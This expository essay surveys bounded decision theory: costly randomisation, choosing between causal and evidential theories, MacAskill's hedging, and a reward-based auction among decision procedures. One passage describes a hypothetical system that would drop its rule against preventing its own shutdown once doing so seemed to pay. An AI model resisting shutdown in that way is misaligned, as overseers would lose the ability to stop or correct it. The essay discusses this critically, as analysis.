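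If a player randomises, at least one of the moves in the mixture does as well on average as the mixture itself, and always playing that move reduces the player's penalty by 1. So nobody randomises in equilibrium. If neither player randomises, at least one of them isn't winning, and that player gains by switching to the move that beats the other's, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium. The argument holds for any penalties that are equal for the three fixed moves and larger for randomising.

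This can happen even when randomising carries no special penalty. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of any program carry no penalty, later steps do, and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A program that tosses the coin at most *m* times can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^*m*, so it cannot play each move with probability one third. A program could toss twice, play rock, paper or scissors on three of the four results, and start again on the fourth, but this gives exact thirds only if there is no limit on the number of tosses. Any program that always stops within the first 10,000 steps therefore favours some move slightly, and the opponent can exploit this with a fixed move that carries no penalty.

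According to *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and the relevant probabilities are computable. Halpern and Pass also point out that a designer can often settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. If the rock-paper-scissors program gives up after 10,000 coin tosses and plays rock, the opponent can gain only about 10^−3010 by always playing paper, and writing a new program to do so would take far more effort than that gain is worth.

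## Choosing which decision theory gets control

Programs that follow different decision theories can select different actions even when they all finish on time. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because agents who do that nearly always find $1,000,000 in it. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and the open box adds $1,000 either way. An agent that has a program for each theory needs a way to choose which one controls its actions.

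### Giving control to the theory expected to yield most

*Making decisions in a real computer*, the post about the network line with 30 instructions per bit, proposes using expected utility for this decision too. It belongs to a short series that began with *Defining the normal computer control problem* (whpearson, 2017), which pointed out that people can't easily control even ordinary computers. The machines pick up malware and faulty updates, and an owner who isn't an expert may have to wipe them.

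The later post argues that a program for a decision theory uses memory and processor time like any other, so a theory may produce little utility because of how its program runs. If the program searches for a proof of something unprovable, its users may not get an answer in their lifetimes. The post therefore suggests giving control to the theory that the system expects to produce the most utility, and leaving it in control for more than one action.

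How much longer the winning theory should stay in control depends on how much utility the agent loses by choosing. Suppose that comparing two theories uses up 5 units of utility and that the better one yields 0.01 units more per decision. The comparison is worthwhile only if the winner stays in control for more than 500 decisions. But the longer it stays, the longer the agent keeps the wrong theory if conditions change. The post leaves open how and how often the system should choose, and where the programs that make the choice would come from.

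The post also suggests using fixed rules for some kinds of decision, such as rules against lying or against preventing the system's own shutdown. The system would keep these rules because they produced the most utility. This protection is weak because a system that came to expect more utility from preventing its shutdown would drop the rule just when the rule mattered, unless its utility function already valued obedience for its own sake.

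A commenter objected that there is no clear line between choosing a theory and choosing an action. Whether to change a line of code is an ordinary question about consequences, even if the line belongs to the agent's own program. An agent with special rules for changing itself would still use its ordinary rules to decide whether to build a successor or change its own code indirectly. The commenter thought it more useful to study how ordinary reasoning applies to the agent itself.

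The post's author replied that the higher level decides which program makes the ordinary decisions, and that a strong enough higher level would give control only to a program that respects its choices. On this view, the objection assumes that the lower level predicts better than the higher one. The author conceded that the lower level probably does predict better in the market-based systems they were working on. The same is probably true wherever computing time is scarce, because a higher level that predicted better than every program below it would use up much of the time the scheme was meant to save.

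A second difficulty is that the meaning of "expected to produce the most utility" depends on the decision theory used to calculate it. If the system compares theories by evidential expected utility, it gives control in Newcomb's problem to the program that takes one box, whose expected payoff is $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. If it compares them by causal expected utility after the prediction, it favours the program that takes both boxes, whose expected payoff is $1,000 higher. The system therefore needs a decision theory before it can choose one. A forum comment, *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives …*, quotes Caspar Oesterheld's view that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories and that finding one is probably as hard as settling which theory is right. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill similarly calls "amount of utility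 achieved" an underspecified test, though he agrees with its spirit.

### Uncertainty about which theory is right

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, has a different reason for wanting a theory of choice among theories, one that would remain if computing were free. Nobody can be certain which decision theory is right, so an agent should take that uncertainty into account as it does any other. The simplest way is to weight each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is right:

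$$MEV(a) = \sum_i C(D_i)\,V_i(a)$$

where *C(D_i)* is the agent's probability for theory *D_i*, and *V_i(a)* is the expected value of action *a* according to that theory.

In Newcomb's problem, taking only the closed box is better by $999,000 according to evidential theory and worse by $1,000 according to causal theory. If utility is just money, the agent should take only the closed box whenever its probability for evidential theory is above 0.001. If the closed box might hold $20 and the open one holds $10, the choice makes a $10 difference under either theory, and the agent should follow whichever theory it thinks is more likely.

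MacAskill's earlier post *Meta decision theory and Newcomb's problem* reverses the stakes. The open box holds a wish that saves a million children. The closed box holds an identical wish and a stick of gum if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential theory favours taking only the closed box, but only by a stick of gum. According to causal theory, leaving the open box means a million needless deaths. MacAskill thinks it is clearly wrong to leave it, and takes this as a sign that people hedge between the two theories.

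One reader replied that ordinary doubt about the predictor explains the intuition just as well. If the predictor might be wrong, an agent who leaves the open box risks a million lives for some gum, so evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill reports having the same intuition when ten thousand lives replace the gum. Even then, evidential theory recommends both boxes if the predictor errs more than about 0.5% of the time, and few people imagining the case are likely to think the predictor is more reliable than that.

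Hedging also accounts for two standard counterexamples. In the Smoking Lesion, a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under evidential theory, people should not smoke, which most people find absurd. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Under causal theory, he should press it if he starts out nearly certain that he isn't one. MacAskill argues that the stakes under evidential theory are lower in the first case than in the second, so an agent unsure of both theories should smoke but not press the button.

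The weighting can itself be causal or evidential. The causal version uses the agent's present probabilities for the theories, since no choice affects which theory is right. The evidential version uses the probabilities the agent would have after learning what it chose. MacAskill's example has Sophie choose between one box and two, with these values in millions of lives:

| | According to evidential theory | According to causal theory |
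|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | 2 | 2 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 3 |

Sophie gives evidential theory a probability of 51%. She also believes that she is typical and that what typical people do is evidence about which theory is right. If she takes both boxes, her probability for causal theory will rise to 60%. Under the causal version, taking both is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, so she should take one box, which is worth 2. Under the evidential version, taking both is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so she should take both. If she follows the evidential version, she will almost certainly save one million lives instead of two.

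The example is a reply to the best-known argument for evidential theory, which is that its followers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Here the evidential version leaves Sophie with less, and MacAskill concludes that the argument fails at the higher level. He adds that the intuition in favour of taking one box gives evidential theory little support, because assigning the theory even a small probability is enough to explain the intuition. The first point is weaker than the second, because Sophie's case depends on her treating her own choice as strong evidence about a philosophical question, which an evidential theorist can call a mistake. People who take one box also still end up richer in the original problem.

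Hedging can also favour evidential theory in practice. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist should act on evidential theory where it conflicts with causal theory, even if she thinks causal theory is significantly more likely to be correct. Evidential theory counts what her choice indicates about others who reason as she does, and an altruist cares about the results of their choices too. Suppose she is 90% confident in causal theory and 10% confident in evidential theory. A generous act loses 1 under causal theory but gains 100 under evidential theory, because it indicates that many others will be generous. The weighted sum is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1, so she should do it.

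The weighted sum has a further drawback for an agent short of time. It requires a value from every theory, so if the program for one theory never finishes, the agent can't compute the sum, however small that theory's probability. Giving control to one theory at a time at least lets the agent ignore a program that doesn't return a value.

### Promises, tests and records

Oesterheld and colleagues judge decision procedures by the rewards an agent receives when it follows them. Their agent faces a series of choices and gets a reward *r_t* between 0 and 1 for the choice at time *t*. The theory never refers to the rewards that the other options would have given.

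A hypothesis is a decision procedure that returns two things at each time *t*, a recommended action and a promise *h_t* of the reward the action will bring. The agent also states an estimate *e_t* of the reward it will get. A test of a hypothesis is a round in which the agent takes the recommended action and counts the result for or against the hypothesis. If *M* is the set of test rounds, the hypothesis's record at time *T* is

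$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \leq T} (r_t - h_t)$$

A hypothesis that promises a reward of 0.6 and delivers 0.6 keeps a record of 0, while the record of one that promises 1 and delivers 0.6 falls by 0.4 with each test.

A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

1. It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, its record at those times must fall without limit.

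Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could meet the first by always taking the worst option and estimating 0, and the second by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis can promise more. Together they require the agent to raise its estimates to match any hypothesis whose promises prove reliable, and then to earn the reward it estimated.

The simpler method of testing each procedure now and then and following the one with the highest average reward can favor a worse procedure, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose an agent chooses between two numbers and gets the chosen number as its reward. The numbers are 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One procedure always picks the larger number, and the other picks the smallest number above one half if there is one. If the agent tests the first only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, their averages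 are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent follows the second, which is worse. Promises prevent this because the first procedure promises 0.9 in even rounds, and the agent can't keep rejecting it without testing it there.

Random testing would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues prefer a theory that doesn't assume the agent can make random choices that its environment can't predict.

### The auction

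To construct such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues put the hypotheses in a numbered list and auction control of each decision among them. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at 0. In round *n*:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or the whole of its account if that is less.
2. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder, and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
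3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Hypothesis *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*n* · *i*²), whether or not it won.

Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Even a hypothesis with a terrible record can therefore eventually build up enough to be tested again. But the total allowance given to all hypotheses grows so slowly that the average per round approaches zero. Accounts start at 0 and can't go negative, so total bids can't exceed total rewards plus total allowances. This limits how much the agent can overestimate. After 1,000 rounds, its estimates are at most about 0.012 too high on average.

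To apply this to Newcomb's problem, divide the payoffs by $1,001,000, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the predictor is always right and the agent faces the problem again and again. Hypothesis 1 recommends both boxes and promises 1, as if the closed box were full. It receives about 0.001. Hypothesis 2 recommends only the closed box, promises 0.999 and receives it. If hypothesis 1 wins the opening tie, the auction begins as follows:

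| Round | Bid for both boxes | Bid for one box | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.375 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.458 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.584 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.784 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 7 | 0.951 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Hypothesis 1 uses up its allowance by promising more reward than the agent receives. After round 8, its allowance has to build up again before each new test, and it next wins in rounds 20, 51, 138 and 372. In the first 1,000 rounds, the agent takes both boxes eight times and its average reward is 0.991. The record of hypothesis 1 is then about −8, and it keeps falling without limit, as the second condition requires.

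A causal decision theorist might object that hypothesis 1 is a caricature, since anyone who takes both boxes and trusts the predictor expects only $1,000. But a hypothesis that recommends both boxes and accurately promises 0.001 gives no grounds for faulting the agent either. Once the agent's estimate has reached 0.999, the hypothesis never promises more than that estimate, so the agent never has to test it.

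The order of the list matters a great deal because the tenth hypothesis gets a hundredth of the first one's allowance. If the winning bid is steady at 0.5, the tenth has to save 0.5 before it can win, which takes at least 3 × 10^21 rounds. A designer can shorten the wait to less than 1,000 rounds with a larger allowance, such as 1/(√*n* · *i*²), which also meets the theory's requirements. But this raises the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to about 0.1.

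### Procedures that run out of time

Every hypothesis must return its recommendation and promise within a set time, so a proof search with no time limit can't enter the auction. The designer can instead enter a version that searches until a cutoff time and then returns a fallback action and a matching promise.

In an invented example, a search finds a proof before the cutoff in 30% of rounds. Acting on the proof brings a reward of 1, and the fallback action brings 0.5. The truncated search promises 1 when it has a proof and 0.5 when it doesn't, so the reward always matches the promise. An agent that covers this search will average at least 0.65 in the long run, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always takes the fallback action. If the search promised 1 even after failing to find a proof, it would lose 0.5 on each such test and would soon be unable to outbid a rival with accurate promises.

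The auction therefore solves the problem, raised in *Making decisions in a real computer*, of a theory that waits for a proof that doesn't exist. It doesn't save computing time, because the agent has to run every active hypothesis in every round to get its recommended action and promised reward. If 20 hypotheses take a second each on one processor, the agent acts after 20 seconds, and the reward must still be worth having by then. A machine with 30 instructions per bit can't hold an auction for every bit.

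Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such agent also needs more computation than its hypotheses. Suppose the agent's program ran within the limit that applies to hypotheses. Then some hypothesis could run that program to compute the agent's action, recommend a different one and promise 1. The agent would never take the recommended action, so it would never test this hypothesis. It would therefore break the second condition if its estimate were below 1 infinitely often in rounds with at least two options.

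The extra computation can be small in one sense. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to some function *g(t)*, the agent can run in time proportional to *g(t)* × *q(t)*, where *q* grows as slowly as the designer likes. To do this, the agent admits new hypotheses very slowly, so a good one far down the list may wait a long time before it can bid. In the dispute over levels, the post's author wanted a higher level strong enough to supervise the programs below it. Here, that level must be at least slightly stronger than all of them.

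### What the agent learns to earn

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two main results about rewards, the first of which concerns options with a guaranteed minimum reward. Suppose that in every round the agent can quickly compute a number *L_t* and identify an option that yields at least *L_t* whenever the agent takes it. Then the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of *L_t*. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises *L_t*. This hypothesis's record never falls below 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least *L_t*, and its average reward must, in the limit, be at least its average estimate.

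The theorem explains why an agent can learn to settle for the guaranteed 0.5 in the earlier offer, where the other option pays 1 only if the agent would take the 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues call this offer the Simplified Adversarial Offer. They base it on a scenario by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), who extend their original scenario to a Dutch book against causal decision theory, with the bets spread over time.

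Many learning methods aim instead to minimise regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward its best option would have given. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that doesn't randomise always has a regret of at least 0.5. If it takes the 0.5, the other option would have given it 1, and if it takes the other option, it gets 0 instead of 0.5.

Randomising can reduce regret, but it can also reduce the reward. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes the first option with probability *p*. The first option pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and the second pays *p*/4 more than the first. The agent's expected regret is therefore *p*²/4. If it never takes the first option, it has no regret and earns 1/4. If it always takes the first option, its regret is 1/4, but it earns 3/4.

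The second result concerns payoffs that are fixed but that the agent cannot predict, such as remote digits of pi. Suppose one option in round *t* pays the 2^*t*-th binary digit of pi and the other pays a known amount *x_t*. Assume that no method within the agent's computing limits can pick out rounds in which the digits average more or less than one half. Then if a hypothesis recommends the digit with a promised payoff slightly below 0.5, the digit will pay at least that much on average, so the agent has to match the hypothesis. If *x_t* alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent learns to bet on the digit when *x_t* is 0.4 and take the known amount when it is 0.6, for an average of 0.55.

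In this way the agent comes to treat a remote digit as a coin flip without being told that the probability is one half. It also doesn't need probabilities for actions it never takes. Those probabilities caused trouble for agents built on logical inductors.

### Limits of the guarantees

All these results hold only in the limit. An agent can take the worst option in each of its first million rounds and still meet both conditions, because a finite number of rounds doesn't affect a long-run average. It can also keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Bounded optimality has the opposite problem because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, bounded-optimal programs are hard to design.

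The agent must also test any hypothesis whose promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate. Like exploration, this testing is dangerous because the agent could try an action that destroys it. The theory can't represent such a loss because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and another round always follows. A designer would have to remove dangerous actions from the agent's options beforehand.

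The theory is also short-sighted, because it only requires the agent to maximise the reward in the current round. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.3 each day, and another gives nothing today but lets the agent get 1 tomorrow. The agent learns to take 0.3 on both days, for a total of 0.6 instead of 1. A designer could treat the two days as one decision, but the agent would then have half as many rounds to learn from. If a plan took a year, the agent would get only one round a year. A designer who sells control for several days at a time must also specify whether another hypothesis can outbid the winner halfway through its plan.

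When two such agents play each other, the conditions leave the outcome largely open. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, they can learn to cooperate, even though each maximises only its present reward. But the theorem also allows outcomes arbitrarily close to mutual defection, because each agent is guaranteed only the 1 it could have secured by itself.

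### Reward as a test of rationality

Judging hypotheses by reward favors some decision theories over others. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents generally side with evidential theory in problems like Newcomb's. A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the auction table and still deny that the table shows what is rational, because in each round the closed box was already full or empty, and taking both boxes would have added 0.001. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being irrational, so their wealth is not an argument for their theory.

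Spencer (*Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, 2019) is convinced that a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks causal theory fails elsewhere. In one of his examples, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope with $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in B if it expected the agent to take A, $100 in A if it expected the agent to take B, and $50 in each if it expected the agent to take the envelope. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. Causal theory therefore never recommends the envelope, and an agent who follows it almost always takes an empty box.

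An auction by reward would choose the envelope here, as Spencer does, but it would also choose one box in Newcomb's problem, which he rejects. Spencer concludes that the right quantity to maximise varies by occasion and is the best one that can guide the agent at the time. This resembles the proposal to switch control between theories, but it again requires a way of scoring theories that doesn't depend on the theory being scored.

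The dispute between causal and evidential theory often matters less to a designer than to a philosopher. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's program, and the designer chooses that program first, then installing a program that takes one box causes the predictor to fill the box. The two theories then agree about which program to install. They disagree only if the prediction came first or depends on something the designer's choice doesn't affect. In those cases, a designer who accepts causal theory has reason to reject the auction, however well the agent does in it.

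### Winner takes all or shares

The auction gives the winning theory complete control of a decision. The alternative is to give each theory a share of control in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The effect depends on what the agent divides. If it divides computing time, the result is dovetailing, which protects the agent from a procedure that never finishes.

Dividing decisions between theories in proportion to the agent's credences is less attractive. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in evidential theory and 40% in causal theory, and lets each control that share of its rounds in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees every choice, the agent averages about 0.6, even after a million rounds, unless its credences change. The auction reached 0.991 in the first 1,000 rounds. Dividing decisions makes more sense when the agent gets no useful feedback, or when it rejects reward as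 a measure of which theory is right.

Proportional shares also limit how much influence a theory can gain from exaggerated stakes. Suppose the agent gives one theory a probability of one in a thousand, and a billion lives are at stake in a choice according to that theory, but only a thousand according to all the others. In a weighted sum, the unlikely theory determines the choice, because a thousandth of a billion is a million. With proportional shares, it gets a thousandth of the resources. *Meta decision theory and Newcomb's problem* concedes that this is a general difficulty for attempts to account for such uncertainty, and suggests that anyone worried about it should bound values at the higher level too. The auction has such a bound, since no promise can exceed 1, and a hypothesis that keeps breaking its promises runs out of money to back them.

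A single choice between one box and two can't be divided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. MacAskill replies that causal and evidential decision theory don't need a parliament, because both measure outcomes on the same scale of utility, so the agent can take the weighted sum. Bargaining could lead to the same actions as the weighted sum if the agent expects to face both Newcomb's problem and the version with the reversed stakes. The evidential delegates would give up a stick of gum in the reversed version in return for $999,000 in Newcomb's problem, and the causal delegates would give up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem to save a million lives in the reversed version.
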